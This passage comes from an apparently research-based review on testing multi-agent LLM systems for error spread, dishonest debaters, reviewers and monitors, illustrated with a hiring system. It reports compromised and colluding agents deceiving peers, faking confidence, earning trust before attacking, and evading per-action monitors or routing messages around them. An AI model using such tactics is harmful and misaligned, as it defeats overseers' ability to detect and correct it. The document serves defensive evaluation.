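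A false message can spread more slowly in one system than in another and still reach almost as far. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, fitted a model of error spread to runs with five agents and five rounds. In a chain built with LangChain, the fitted spread rate was 0.985 and the final attack success rate was 96.1%. In a chain built with MetaGPT, the fitted spread rate was 0.593, but the final attack success rate was still 94.4%. An evaluator who stopped the runs early might have judged the MetaGPT system much safer.

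The model was typically off by about 1 percentage point for the LangChain runs, but by about 22 points for MetaGPT. This may be because MetaGPT's agents also use a shared message pool, so they may not form a strict chain.

### Balancing accuracy against spread

More links expose agents to more errors, but they also let agents compare more answers. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, adapt a model of infectious disease to study this trade-off. An agent may not have received a false claim, may have received it without repeating it, may be repeating it, or may have rejected it. If every agent has two-way links to k others, the early spread of the claim depends on:

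R = qτk

Here q is the chance that an agent repeats a claim it receives, and τ is the expected number of times an agent sends the claim over each link before it corrects itself. R is roughly the number of new agents that each spreading agent persuades. In the model, a claim tends to die out when R is below 1 and can grow when R is above 1. For less regular graphs, k is the spectral radius, which Parks and Alharthi used to predict how errors build up.

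In the model, each agent also needs a minimum number of links to reach a given accuracy. Each agent takes a majority vote over its own answer and its neighbours' answers. In one example with 32 agents, each answer is right 65% of the time, and an agent needs 16 neighbours for its vote to be right at least 90% of the time. With τ set to 0.12, the outcome depends on how readily agents repeat a false claim.

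| Chance of repeating the claim (q) | R with 16 links per agent | Numbers of links that meet both requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | None |

The accuracy requirement assumes that the answers are independent, and a shared false message violates that assumption. If agents make the same mistakes, 16 neighbours may not be enough, and adding more could spread the message further without the expected gain in accuracy.

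The result also changes if each sender has a fixed budget to divide among its recipients. R then equals q times the budget, however many links the sender has. This could apply when an agent can send only a limited number of messages, but not when it broadcasts the same full message to everyone, as in a typical fully connected discussion. Evaluators comparing topologies should therefore record whether more links mean more messages.

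R describes only the start of the spread. In simulations with a fixed budget and R equal to 1.2, the claim reached at least 7 of the 32 agents in 16% to 28% of runs, depending on the number of links.

Niu and colleagues also tested six agents running grok-4.3 on 36 invented questions. One agent started with a false answer, and the researchers counted how many of its direct neighbours accepted it. On average, 0.67 neighbours accepted it in a ring, 1.33 when each agent had four links, and 1.67 when all the agents were connected to each other. One third of the exposed neighbours accepted the answer in all three arrangements, so the additional links exposed more agents to it but did not make each message more persuasive.

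This experiment confirms that the procedure worked as designed, but it shows little about how easily real agents are misled, because the agents hardly used their ordinary judgement. Each agent saw a reliability score for its own information and another for the neighbour's message, and the model followed the scores every time. The neighbour's score was higher in exactly one third of cases. In the 12 questions that continued until the spread stopped, the false answer reached 20% of the other agents in the ring and 33% in both denser systems.

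Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, found evidence of a similar trade-off in accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Moderately sparse systems did best because they held back errors while still passing on useful information. Weckbecker and colleagues cite this work in one place for the claim that dense systems spread errors less, and in another for the claim that sparse systems do. Ranking systems only by density doesn't distinguish between stopping errors and reaching the right answer.

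Shen, Liu and colleagues recommend dense links around accurate agents and sparse links around error-prone ones. This could help with ordinary mistakes, but it is risky if an attacker takes over an agent with a good record. In the hiring system, a references agent that was given more links because it was accurate would also have more routes for spreading a false report. An evaluator should therefore test the design with its most connected agent compromised.

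## Testing debate and mutual checking among agents

Once an evaluator knows how far a false message spreads, the next step is to test whether other agents can stop it. They might debate the sender or review its work before anyone relies on it. An agent can correct only what reaches it, so the topology may affect how well these safeguards work.

### How a debate works

*Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual debate procedure. Every agent first answers the same question alone. Each then reads the latest answers from the agents connected to it and revises its own. After a set number of rounds, the agents take a majority vote. In some other designs, a judge reads the arguments and decides instead.

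Motger and colleagues count a system as a debate only if the agents work on the same task and can oppose one another over several rounds. The hiring system doesn't qualify because each agent does a separate job. To turn it into a debate, the employer would ask all five agents whether to interview the applicant.

Debate is an appealing safeguard because an agent that misreads a reference may correct itself after seeing the others' reasoning, and if it doesn't, the vote can still overrule it. This works only if the agents make different mistakes and find good arguments more convincing than bad ones. A mistaken agent also has to hear from one that is right, which takes longer when the two aren't directly connected.

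### Accuracy with many or few links

Li and colleagues tested six agents with different numbers of neighbours. Density is the number of two-way links divided by the largest possible number, so it is 1 when every agent is linked to every other and 2/5 in a ring. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems.

| Density | Neighbours per agent | Algebra | School mathematics | Input tokens saved on algebra |
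|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 64.0% | 84.5% | |
| 4/5 | 4 | 67.5% | 83.5% | 14.6% |
| 3/5 | 3 | 63.0% | 86.5% | 29.2% |
| 2/5 | 2 | 66.0% | 84.5% | 41.5% |

The results show that a ring can be about as accurate as a fully connected group at a much lower cost. They don't support a ranking of densities, because the best density differs between the two columns and each test used only 100 questions.

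To reduce random variation, Li and colleagues reused the same first-round answers in every topology. An evaluator could do the same and add a fault to one of those answers before the agents exchange them.

They also asked agents which of two replies people had judged less harmful. A single GPT-3.5 answer matched the human labels 66.0% of the time, a vote without debate 67.0%, and a fully connected debate 67.5%. Two thirds of the small gain on this task came from the vote.

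Later studies also found small differences. *Rethinking Multi-Agent Intelligence Through the Lens of Small-World Networks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared four topologies with eight agents. A small-world network, which has mostly local links and a few long shortcuts, was about as accurate as the others, and its agents moved towards agreement more steadily. The paper argues that the shortcuts could also help override misinformation, but it did not test this with a dishonest agent. The agents could move just as steadily towards agreement on a false answer.

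*Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, compared ways of connecting eight agents when each heard from two others per round. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 76.3% in a ring, 77.1% in a small-world arrangement and 76.9% with two random peers each round. A method that learned which links to keep scored 76.3%.

The number of rounds affected token use more than the links between agents did. Stopping the random version after 3 rounds instead of 14 gave 77.3% accuracy and used about a fifth of the tokens. But shorter debates were sometimes less accurate. GPT-4.1's accuracy on school mathematics was 96.0% after 14 rounds and 91.3% after 3.

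*PEAR* (Feng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger benefit from choosing the links carefully. Its system connects confident agents to uncertain ones that disagree with them, and gives fewer outgoing links to agents that have already persuaded many others. It beat the strongest competing debate method by up to 9 percentage points. The system also has each critic write its critique for a particular recipient, so the links may not explain the whole gain.

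This design needs a separate test with an attacker because agents report their own confidence. A compromised agent could always claim to be certain and so gain access to the most uncertain agents. The limit on past influence might contain it, but only after it had persuaded some of those agents.

None of these accuracy results shows that the topologies resist a dishonest participant equally well. *NetSafe* found that the topologies were about equally accurate when all agents were honest, but differed in accuracy when an attacker was present.

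### A debater that argues for the wrong answer

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested a fully connected debate between one dishonest agent and two honest ones. The dishonest agent received a wrong answer and instructions to persuade the others to accept it. The debate lasted three rounds and ended in a majority vote that included the dishonest agent.

Between the first and final rounds, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 groups fell by 20 to 30 percentage points on all four sets of questions. The accuracy of GPT-4o groups changed much less, with results ranging from a 6-point loss to a 9-point gain. The dishonest GPT-4o agent became more persuasive when it wrote several arguments and a second model picked the best one. On questions about common misconceptions, this turned the group's 3-point gain in accuracy into a 5-point loss.

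Comparing the first and final rounds is important because a dishonest agent lowers the group's accuracy even if it persuades nobody. Suppose each honest agent is right 80% of the time, independently. A majority vote among three honest agents is correct 89.6% of the time. If one of the three is replaced by an agent that always votes for the wrong answer, both of the others have to be right, which happens only 64% of the time. This drop of about 26 percentage points occurs before the agents exchange any messages.

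Changing the links between agents can limit a compromised agent's ability to persuade the others, but it can't restore the vote lost to that agent. An evaluator should therefore record the majority after the first and last rounds, and calculate it both with and without the compromised agent's vote. Otherwise, a topology that prevents all persuasion could still look unsafe.

Honest agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back, even when debates ran for up to nine rounds. Adding agents, up to a total of six, raised overall accuracy, but accuracy still fell by a similar proportion as the debate went on. Warning the honest agents about a possible adversary helped some models but not all.

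Amayuelas and colleagues kept every group fully connected, so their experiment can't show whether a ring would have done better. The studies that varied the links, such as *NetSafe*, found that whether a ring does better depends partly on the attacker's position in the network and how long it keeps arguing.

### A guarantee for agents that exchange numbers

In control engineering, *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) gives a precise answer to a simpler version of this problem, in which agents each hold a number and try to agree on one value while some of them misbehave. Each agent knows only its own number and its neighbours'.

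Suppose at most F agents are faulty. In every round, each normal agent looks at the neighbours' numbers above its own and discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the F lowest numbers below its own. It then averages its own number with the neighbours' numbers that remain.

Whether this works depends on the graph's robustness. A graph is r-robust if, for any two groups of agents with no members in common, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. This ensures that new information can enter one of the groups even after its members discard some of what they hear.

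A stricter property, (r, s)-robustness, counts the agents that have at least r neighbours outside their own group. For any two groups, these must include every agent in one group or at least s agents across both.

The theorem, as restated in *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017), covers up to F malicious agents, which can hold any number but must send the same one to all their neighbours. The normal agents are certain to converge on a single value within the range of their starting numbers if and only if the graph is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. If faulty agents can send different numbers to different neighbours, (2F + 1)-robustness is sufficient.

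With one faulty agent among five, the graph has to be (2, 2)-robust. A fully connected graph meets this condition because the smaller of any two non-overlapping groups has at most two members, each with at least three neighbours outside the group.

Suppose the hiring agents score an applicant out of 100, and a compromised references agent always gives 0. With equal weights, the first round goes as follows.

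| Agent | Starting score | Scores discarded | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | 60 | 70 and 0 | 62 |
| Skills | 62 | 70 and 0 | 62 |
| Compliance | 64 | 70 and 0 | 62 |
| Hiring | 70 | 0 | 64 |
| References | 0 | | 0 |

Each normal agent keeps at least two of its four neighbours' scores. The gap between the normal agents shrinks from 10 points to 2, and the false score has no effect on them. If they had averaged all five scores, each would have moved to 51.2.

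In a two-way ring, an agent has only two neighbours and may discard both of their scores. Suppose the intake and skills agents, which are neighbours, start at 60 and the other three start at 70. Each agent on the boundary between the two groups discards the one score that differs from its own, so no agent ever changes its score, even though none is faulty. A star fails too, because an outer agent receives only the hub's score and discards it whenever it differs from its own.

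Adding links doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) describes two groups in which each agent has one neighbour in the other group. Every agent discards that neighbour's number, so the groups can keep disagreeing no matter how many links each has internally.

### Why the guarantee doesn't cover language models

The theorem depends on every normal agent following the update rule exactly. A language model processes the whole message before weighting it, so a persuasive argument or a hidden instruction can affect it even if it was told to ignore extreme views. Amayuelas and colleagues tested fully connected groups with no step that removed messages before the agents read them.

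"Extreme" also has no clear meaning for most answers, such as explanations of a gap in someone's employment history, because they can't be ordered the way scores can. If the choice is between interview and rejection, discarding the outlier may just mean discarding the minority answer, which could be right.

Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the normal agents will agree, and they can agree on a wrong score. If they all start between 60 and 70 because they misread the same reference, they will agree on a score in that range. They also converge gradually over many rounds, whereas most debates last only a few.

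An employer could still use the rule for part of the system by having the agents exchange only scores and using ordinary software to discard the extremes and average the rest. The theorem would then cover the scores, provided the agents exchanged no text that could influence them in some other way. But removing the text would also remove the arguments that make debate useful.

### Challengers and inspectors

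A review role instructs agents to look for mistakes. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured how much damage one faulty agent did in six existing systems, then tested two review roles. The researchers made the agent faulty by either rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserting errors into its messages.

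| Structure | Systems tested | Average loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with one-way messages | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 23.7% |
| Flat, with two-way messages between equals | Camel, SPP | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical, with a higher-level agent | MAD, AgentVerse | 5.5% |

Huang and colleagues recommend hierarchical systems on this basis. However, the systems also differ in their prompts, roles and number of agents. Self-collaboration and SPP were tested only on code, the task most sensitive to errors, while both hierarchical systems were tested on all four tasks. The size of the hierarchical advantage is also uncertain, because the losses in the paper's conclusion, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault, can't average to 5.5%.

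They attribute the advantage to the higher-level agent seeing several attempts at the same task. In MAD, for example, a judge compares two debaters' answers. If so, the repeated work matters more than the hierarchy. A hiring agent that receives one report from each specialist is in the same position as the judge, but it doesn't have multiple attempts at the same task to compare.

The first review role, the Challenger, is an added instruction that lets every agent question the work it receives. The second, the Inspector, is an extra agent that intercepts all messages and corrects them. The table shows the accuracy of Self-collaboration, a chain of three agents, on programming problems. The chain scored 76.2% with no fault and no added review.

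| Review | Faulty instructions | Errors inserted into messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 40.9% |
| Challenger | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| Inspector | 74.4% | 67.7% |
| Both | 75.0% | 73.8% |

Together, the two roles recovered 96% of the accuracy lost to faulty instructions and 93% of that lost to inserted errors. They did this by checking the work, without changing who communicated with whom. Huang and colleagues also tested the roles on Camel, a flat pair of agents, but not on a hierarchical system, so an evaluator can't assume that the roles would help where a judge already compares several answers.

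The choice of errors to test with could make a reviewer look better than it is. Obvious errors sometimes improved the results, because they prompted another agent to ask for corrections, which also fixed older mistakes. But a code comment stating that someone had already corrected a bug could persuade agents in all six systems to accept the faulty code. A reviewer test should include this kind of reassurance, such as a note from the references agent that it has already confirmed the applicant's dates.

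The faulty agent's role also mattered. MetaGPT's accuracy on code was 26.8% with a faulty programmer and 22.0% with a faulty product manager, which gives the programmer its instructions. Testing a reviewer only against mistakes by the specialists could therefore miss more damaging mistakes by the agent that instructs them.

### Giving unreliable agents less weight

Instead of correcting a message, a system can learn to trust its sender less. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give every agent a score, initially 0.5. After each question, the system rates the final answer from −1 to 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. It then calculates:

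new score = old score × (1 + learning rate × contribution × reward)

If the learning rate is 0.5 and the final answer receives a reward of −1, the score of an agent that contributed 60% of the answer drops from 0.5 to 0.35, while the score of one that contributed 10% drops only to 0.475. A coordinator uses the scores when it combines the agents' next answers.

The experiments used five agents, three of them adversarial, so an ordinary vote could easily fail. In one topology, the system drew six random links for each question. In another, it linked the agents in a chain ordered by credibility. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics and the gain over a coordinator that did not receive the scores.

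| Model | Random links | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.5% (+8 points) | 43.0% (+20 points) |
| Mistral 7B | 12.0% (+6 points) | 13.0% (+11 points) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.5% (+10.5 points) | 60.0% (+10 points) |

For Llama, the scores helped more in the chain, but the randomly linked system was still more accurate. For Qwen, the gain was almost the same in both. The method therefore kept much of its benefit when the links changed. This isn't a clean test of transfer, though, because the scores determined the order of the chain. Open-ended research questions were an exception, as Mistral's chain lost 7 points on them.

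The method needs a reliable way to rate each answer. The experiments used a stronger model to judge answers and relied on a coordinator that Ebrahimi and colleagues assume is trustworthy. An employer may not learn for months whether a hiring recommendation was good, and may never learn whether a rejected applicant would have done well.

A patient attacker could also behave well until it had earned a high score. An evaluator should test for this by compromising an agent after a period of honest work. Repeating the test after any rewiring would be sensible, because an agent's contribution depends partly on how many others receive its messages, so a score learned at the edge of a star network may be a poor guide to the same agent's contribution at the hub.

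*Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) uses confidence, disagreement and past reliability to choose the links between agents. The evaluator therefore can't hold the topology fixed while testing the safeguard, and has to compare the whole system with one that chooses its links differently.

### Group chat, review and a safety lead

Srinivasan and colleagues found that their coding teams were less safe than a single agent, and tested whether communication or review could restore the lost safety. The programmers in these star-shaped teams could not message one another. One version added a group chat for the programmers and their manager, which connected every agent to every other.

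In other versions, each programmer's work needed approval from the manager, a separate agent assigned to that programmer, or another programmer. The researchers tried each arrangement with ordinary instructions and with instructions to check the safety of the whole system. None of the six combinations reliably brought the team back to the single agent's level.

The other main measures were a safety lead, who could change any part of the program, and a safety document that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The table shows how many percentage points each measure added to the original team's safety score. The last column shows how far ahead the single agent was.

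| Task and model | Group chat | Safety lead | Safety document | Lead and document | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, Claude Mythos Preview | 54.2 | 78.9 | 53.5 | 84.2 | 59.5 |
| Sepsis, Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.9 | 23.1 | 15.8 | 29.0 | 35.7 |
| Sepsis, Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.8 | 37.6 | 7.3 | 36.1 | 34.8 |
| Sepsis, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.3 | 15.9 | 5.3 | 19.1 | 0.9 |
| Sepsis, Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.3 | −0.6 | 10.5 | 10.9 | 4.7 |
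| News, average of five models | 4.3 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 12.4 |

Adding links through the group chat almost closed the gap for Mythos Preview but did not narrow it for Opus 4.6, whose gap was also large. An evaluator who tested only one of these models could reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

The safety lead worked better than the chat on the sepsis task for four of the five models. On the news task, where the team had to recommend articles without spreading misinformation, the lead alone added only 1.5 points. The lead and the document together were the most dependable, but they still left about a third of the average gap on the news task.

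Naming a single safety lead seems to have been important. In another version, every programmer was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could fix any part of it. Each had much the same authority as the safety lead, but this did not reliably close the gap, which is consistent with diffusion of responsibility.

A program could get a perfect sepsis score by treating everyone, because the score ignores unnecessary treatment. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and the team was supposed to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Within that limit, the program could treat at most 14 patients and so catch at most half of the sepsis cases. When the Mythos Preview team had both a lead and a document, it scored about 25 points higher than the single agent. Some of this gain may come from treating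 more patients at greater cost to the hospital, so an evaluator should report the cost too.

The tests covered only Claude models, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and team design. Srinivasan and colleagues also compared flat and hierarchical teams directly, on consulting proposals that a language model scored for ethics from 1 to 7. When the instructions put business first, a flat team of eleven Opus 4.7 agents scored 0.81 points lower than a single agent, and a hierarchical team of twelve scored 0.95 points lower.

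That ranking isn't reliable, because more than half of the single-agent runs had no score. When the researchers used only the four scenarios with complete data, the flat team had the larger gap, 0.68 compared with 0.51. Both teams did worse than the single agent in every version of the analysis, but the evidence doesn't show which team's topology was safer.

### Links between agents with different users

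*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user but shared a resource, such as a budget or a calendar. It compared three arrangements: one coordinator for all the users, a team whose members could message one another, and a team without messaging. Replacing the coordinator with a team also changes the number of agents and their goals, so this comparison provides little evidence about topology. Comparing the two teams is more useful because they differ mainly in whether the agents can send messages.

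When Claude Opus 5 agents shared a computing budget, messaging raised their result from 7% to 30% of the best possible. In a clinic where agents booked urgent appointments, it lowered their success rate from 81.0% to 69.5%. The clinic's agents shared patient notes, so they could still exchange information without messaging each other.

Adding a lead improved the budget teams' results at every team size, but when agents placed group orders and bookings, letting only a lead complete the purchase barely helped. In reruns of cases where Opus 5 teams had ignored a user's request, the teams honoured it 47.4% of the time with a lead, compared with 45.5% with the setup unchanged.

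The problem was often timing. In runs that ended in a purchase, the request had been sent to the purchasing agent at least 94% of the time but was in that agent's context when it bought only 47% to 67% of the time. When Paliskara and colleagues blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% of the previously failed Opus 5 cases succeeded.

The same thing could happen to a reviewer's objection in the hiring system. If the compliance agent objects to a rejection letter while the hiring agent is already sending it, the log will show that the objection was delivered, even though it came too late to stop the letter. An evaluator should check that the objection was in the hiring agent's input before the letter went out, and repeat the test with the objection arriving at different times.

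## Testing monitors that read messages and actions

A monitor can read any messages and actions the developer chooses, while a reviewer depends on what the other agents send it. Connecting the agents differently can still change what reaches the monitor, even if nobody changes the monitor.

### What a monitor can see from each position

Suppose the employer attaches a monitor to the hiring agent to read every message that agent sends or receives. The table uses the five-agent wiring of Chataigner and colleagues and counts one message per link.

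| System | Messages sent | Messages the monitor reads |
|---|---|---|
| Star, with the hiring agent as hub | 8 | 8 |
| Chain, with the hiring agent last | 4 | 1 |
| Mesh, with three neighbours each | 15 | About 6 |
| Fully connected | 20 | 8 |

The same monitor reads every message in the star but only a quarter of those in the chain. If the references agent makes a suspicious claim and the compliance agent leaves it out of its summary, the monitor in the chain never reads the claim. A monitor on an outer agent of the star would also read only a quarter of the messages, two out of eight.

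Counting links overstates how much a monitor misses when agents broadcast. If every agent in the fully connected system sends the same text to the other four, a monitor that reads one agent's incoming and outgoing messages sees all five texts. It misses messages only if the other agents also write to one another privately.

Messages are also only part of the record. *MAS-Guard* (2026), which proposes a guardrail for single agents and teams, lists tool calls, tool results and handoffs among the events a safeguard may intercept. A monitor that reads only the hub's messages would see the references agent's report but not the web search behind it. If the references agent belongs to another company, the employer may have access only to the messages it exchanges.

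A monitor that reads the whole log avoids most of these gaps if the log is complete. To prevent harm, it also has to read each step before the step takes effect.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, point out that a monitor can judge every message correctly and still miss harm that forms only when the messages are combined. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that when a coordinator divides a harmful request among several agents, the purpose may not be clear from any single agent's log. In a star, the coordinator's log contains all the assignments, but a chain or mesh may have no agent with a comparable record, so the monitor has to combine several logs.

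### ORBIT's four defences

Hagag and colleagues used ORBIT, released in September 2026, to compare four defences. Two of these are the monitor, which scores one message or action at a time, and the guardian, which also reads the same agent's history. Both use a small model, GPT-5 Nano, as the judge. When either blocks a tool call, the system tells the agent, which can then try something else.

The third defence is a system prompt that warns the agent about attacks every time it calls its model. The fourth is the dual-model defence, in which a model without tools reads untrusted material, such as a web page, and writes a summary. The agent that has the tools sees only the summary.

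The main results come from stars. The table gives attack success rates.

| Defence | Harmful browser tasks | Requests for malicious code | One compromised coding agent | Colluding coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 11.2% | 72% | 30% |
| System prompt | 7% | 0% | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor | 10% | 0% | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian | 9% | 0% | 12% | 34% |
| Dual-model | 9% | 8.8% | 48% | 24% |

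Hagag and colleagues chose the most vulnerable model for each task, so the columns use different models: Qwen3-235B for the browser, GPT-4o for malicious code and GPT-5.4 for the last two columns. Comparisons within a column are therefore more reliable than comparisons between columns, although the last two columns use the same model and the same 50 coding tasks.

In the browser, all four defences reduced the share of harmful tasks that Qwen3-235B completed by similar amounts, at least 26 percentage points each. Different language models judged the undefended and defended runs, but a difference between judges probably can't explain such a large drop. Without a defence, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 3% and 5% of the harmful browser tasks, so the test could hardly show a benefit for them.

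The dual-model defence reduced performance on ordinary coding work by 9.2 points, because the summaries left out information the agents needed. It also did little against requests for malicious code, where the harm comes from the user's request rather than from outside material.

### A change of threat and a change of topology

The monitor cut the success rate of a single compromised agent by 60 points but had no measurable effect on collusion. This is a failure of threat transfer, because the attack changed while the topology stayed the same. Testing topology transfer would require running the same attack in a different topology.

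The monitor reduced collusion by a smaller proportion than it reduced other attacks, so its weaker effect isn't explained by collusion succeeding less often without the monitor and leaving less to prevent. An equal proportional reduction would have cut collusion from 30% to 5%, a fall of 25 points. The 95% confidence interval for the actual change runs from a 14-point fall to a 14-point rise.

Missing coverage probably doesn't explain the failure either, because the monitor checked every agent's actions in both tests. Hagag and colleagues attribute the failure to judging each action separately, since colluding agents' actions can look harmless individually. The guardian has the same weakness because it keeps a separate log for each agent. None of the four defences reads both agents' actions together, so a monitor that does would be useful to test next.

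The monitor's instructions may have contributed too. ORBIT's published list of warning signs has an entry for compromised agents but none for collusion. An evaluator could check this by giving the monitor equally specific instructions for both threats.

For the coding tasks, the evidence on the monitor fills only half of the grid that an evaluator would need.

| | One compromised agent | Colluding agents |
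|---|---|---|
| Star | 72% without the monitor, 12% with it | 30% without, 30% with |
| Mesh | Not reported | Not reported |

The browser experiments have the same gap, because they test the mesh only without defences. Qwen3-235B completed 22% of the harmful tasks in the mesh and 36% in the star. The monitor's 26-point reduction in the star therefore can't carry over unchanged to the mesh, where even a perfect monitor could remove only 22 points.

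ORBIT does report results for all four defences in a mesh for one task, in which three of four agents colluded to get a better share of software jobs. The colluding agents gained no measurable advantage over the honest one in any topology, even without a defence. Because there was no measurable advantage for a defence to prevent, the test can't show whether a defence that works in one topology also works in another.

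*AEP* (2026), a study of how agents communicate, comes closer to testing this. It added the same guard model to two ways of sending messages, contacting chosen peers directly and broadcasting, and kept the tasks and underlying network the same. Some agents returned believable but false claims.

The guard's benefit depended on how the agents exchanged messages and how many were malicious. When 40% of the agents were malicious, the guard reduced the loss in task score from 100% to 50% with direct contact, but only from 35% to 30% with broadcasting. With 10% malicious agents and direct contact, the guard increased the loss from 1.7% to 35.7%. These results come from one coding setting, and the guard had no instructions written for this threat.

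The pattern of links can also matter very little. *MeshHeal* (2026) tests a system in which agents review their neighbours' work and stop relying on neighbours that perform badly. With a third of the agents degraded, the system isolated every degraded agent in both sparse and fully connected networks of 96, 288 and 576 agents. Accuracy differed by at most one percentage point between the sparse and fully connected networks, although the sparse network of 576 agents had under 1% of the links in the fully connected one.

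The degraded agents in MeshHeal did consistently worse work, so a few neighbours had enough evidence to identify them. This suggests that a monitor can still work when agents are connected differently, if each agent's own output reveals the problem. The experiment doesn't show that neighbours could identify agents that were deliberately hiding an attack.

### False alarms increase with the number of messages

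If a monitor wrongly flags each harmless message with probability α, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among K messages is:

1 − (1 − α)ᴷ

If a monitor has a 1% error rate per message and its errors are independent, it has a 4% chance (1 − 0.99⁴) of making at least one error on the 4 messages sent in a chain of five agents. Over three rounds, five agents send 24 messages in a star and 60 in a fully connected system, which raises the chance to 21% and 45%, respectively.

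It is a strong assumption that false alarms are independent, because if an agent broadcasts one text to four others, a monitor will probably give all four copies the same verdict. Checking each text once would cut the fully connected system's chance of at least one false alarm from 45% to 14%. Hu and Wang show that without independence, this chance is at most Kα, which is 60% for the 60 messages. It could be as low as 1% if the false alarms always occurred together.

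The average number of false alarms is the same whether or not they occur independently. Over 1,000 harmless applications, the monitor would raise about 40 in the chain, 240 in the star and 600 in the fully connected system. If a person has to investigate each one, this figure may be more useful than the chance that an application triggers at least one false alarm.

The evaluator can raise the alarm threshold to bring the rate back down, but the monitor then misses more attacks. The next table shows this tradeoff for a hypothetical monitor. Its scores for harmless and harmful messages follow two bell curves of equal width, with averages three standard deviations apart.

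| System | False alarms per application at 1% per message | Error rate per message needed for 4% per application | Chance of catching one harmful message at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 4% | 1% | 75% |
| Star | 21% | 0.17% | 53% |
| Fully connected | 45% | 0.067% | 42% |

An attacker that sends several harmful messages gives the monitor several chances to catch one. If the monitor's misses were independent, it would catch at least one of three separate messages 80% of the time in the fully connected system. A busier topology makes a single harmful message harder to catch, but it doesn't necessarily protect an attacker that keeps sending them.

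Hagag and colleagues measured this trade-off in ORBIT by testing three thresholds with one compromised coding agent. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 72% of the time. The researchers counted false blocks over 50 harmless tasks.

| Threshold | Attack success, monitor | False blocks, monitor | Attack success, guardian | False blocks, guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 27 | 12% | 31 |
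| 0.8 | 20% | 10 | 24% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 3 | 32% | 4 |

Raising the monitor's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 removed 24 of the 27 false blocks and increased attack success by 18 points. The monitor still kept 42 points of its original 60-point reduction in attack success, or 70%, although the paper describes this as losing most of the security gain.

The false blocks were also clustered. The monitor's 27 blocks at the lowest threshold fell in 14 of the 50 tasks, whereas blocks scattered at random would have affected about 21. The formula for independent errors would therefore have overestimated the number of affected tasks. Longer tasks give the monitor more to check, and an agent that retries a blocked action may trigger the monitor again.

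Because real errors cluster, measuring the false alarm rate for whole runs is better than calculating it from the rate per message. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false alarm risk as the chance that a safe sequence triggers an alarm at any step. *E-valuator* (2025) gives a method for controlling this risk. The evaluator records the highest score in each safe run, then sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of those scores exceeds it. The method does not assume that errors within a run are independent, and it allows for runs of different lengths.

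For the hiring system, this means collecting clean runs in every topology and setting a separate threshold for each. The evaluator should report attack detection at both the supplier's original threshold and the new one. The first result shows what happens if the employer rewires the system without recalibrating the monitor, and the second shows how much of the problem recalibration can fix.

Recalibration works poorly if harmless and harmful runs get similar scores. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) examined 510 alarms from four combinations of monitor and dataset and found 39.4% to 57.9% concerned safe runs. True and false alarms often had similar scores, so a higher threshold would discard some of both. The share of false alarms would probably be higher in a hiring system where few applicants attempt an attack.

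### Choosing where to put the monitor

The employer could put a monitor beside the hiring agent, on every link, or only on the tool that sends the final letter. The table gives the number of checks per application over the same number of rounds as before, with the chance of a false alarm at 1% per check.

| Position | Chain | Star | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the hiring agent | 1 (1%) | 24 (21%) | 24 (21%) |
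| Every link | 4 (4%) | 24 (21%) | 60 (45%) |
| Final letter | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) |

A central monitor suits the star because all messages already pass through one point. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) borrows from computer networks the principle that central enforcement works only if all traffic goes through the enforcement point. A shared file or private link between two specialists would let messages bypass the monitor.

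The monitor also needs to be separate from the hub agent. Abedini and colleagues tested six-agent systems built on six families of models. Attacks succeeded 65% of the time when the attacker was the hub and 24% of the time when it was an outer agent. If the hiring agent did its own filtering, an attacker who compromised it would disable the filter and gain the most influential position.

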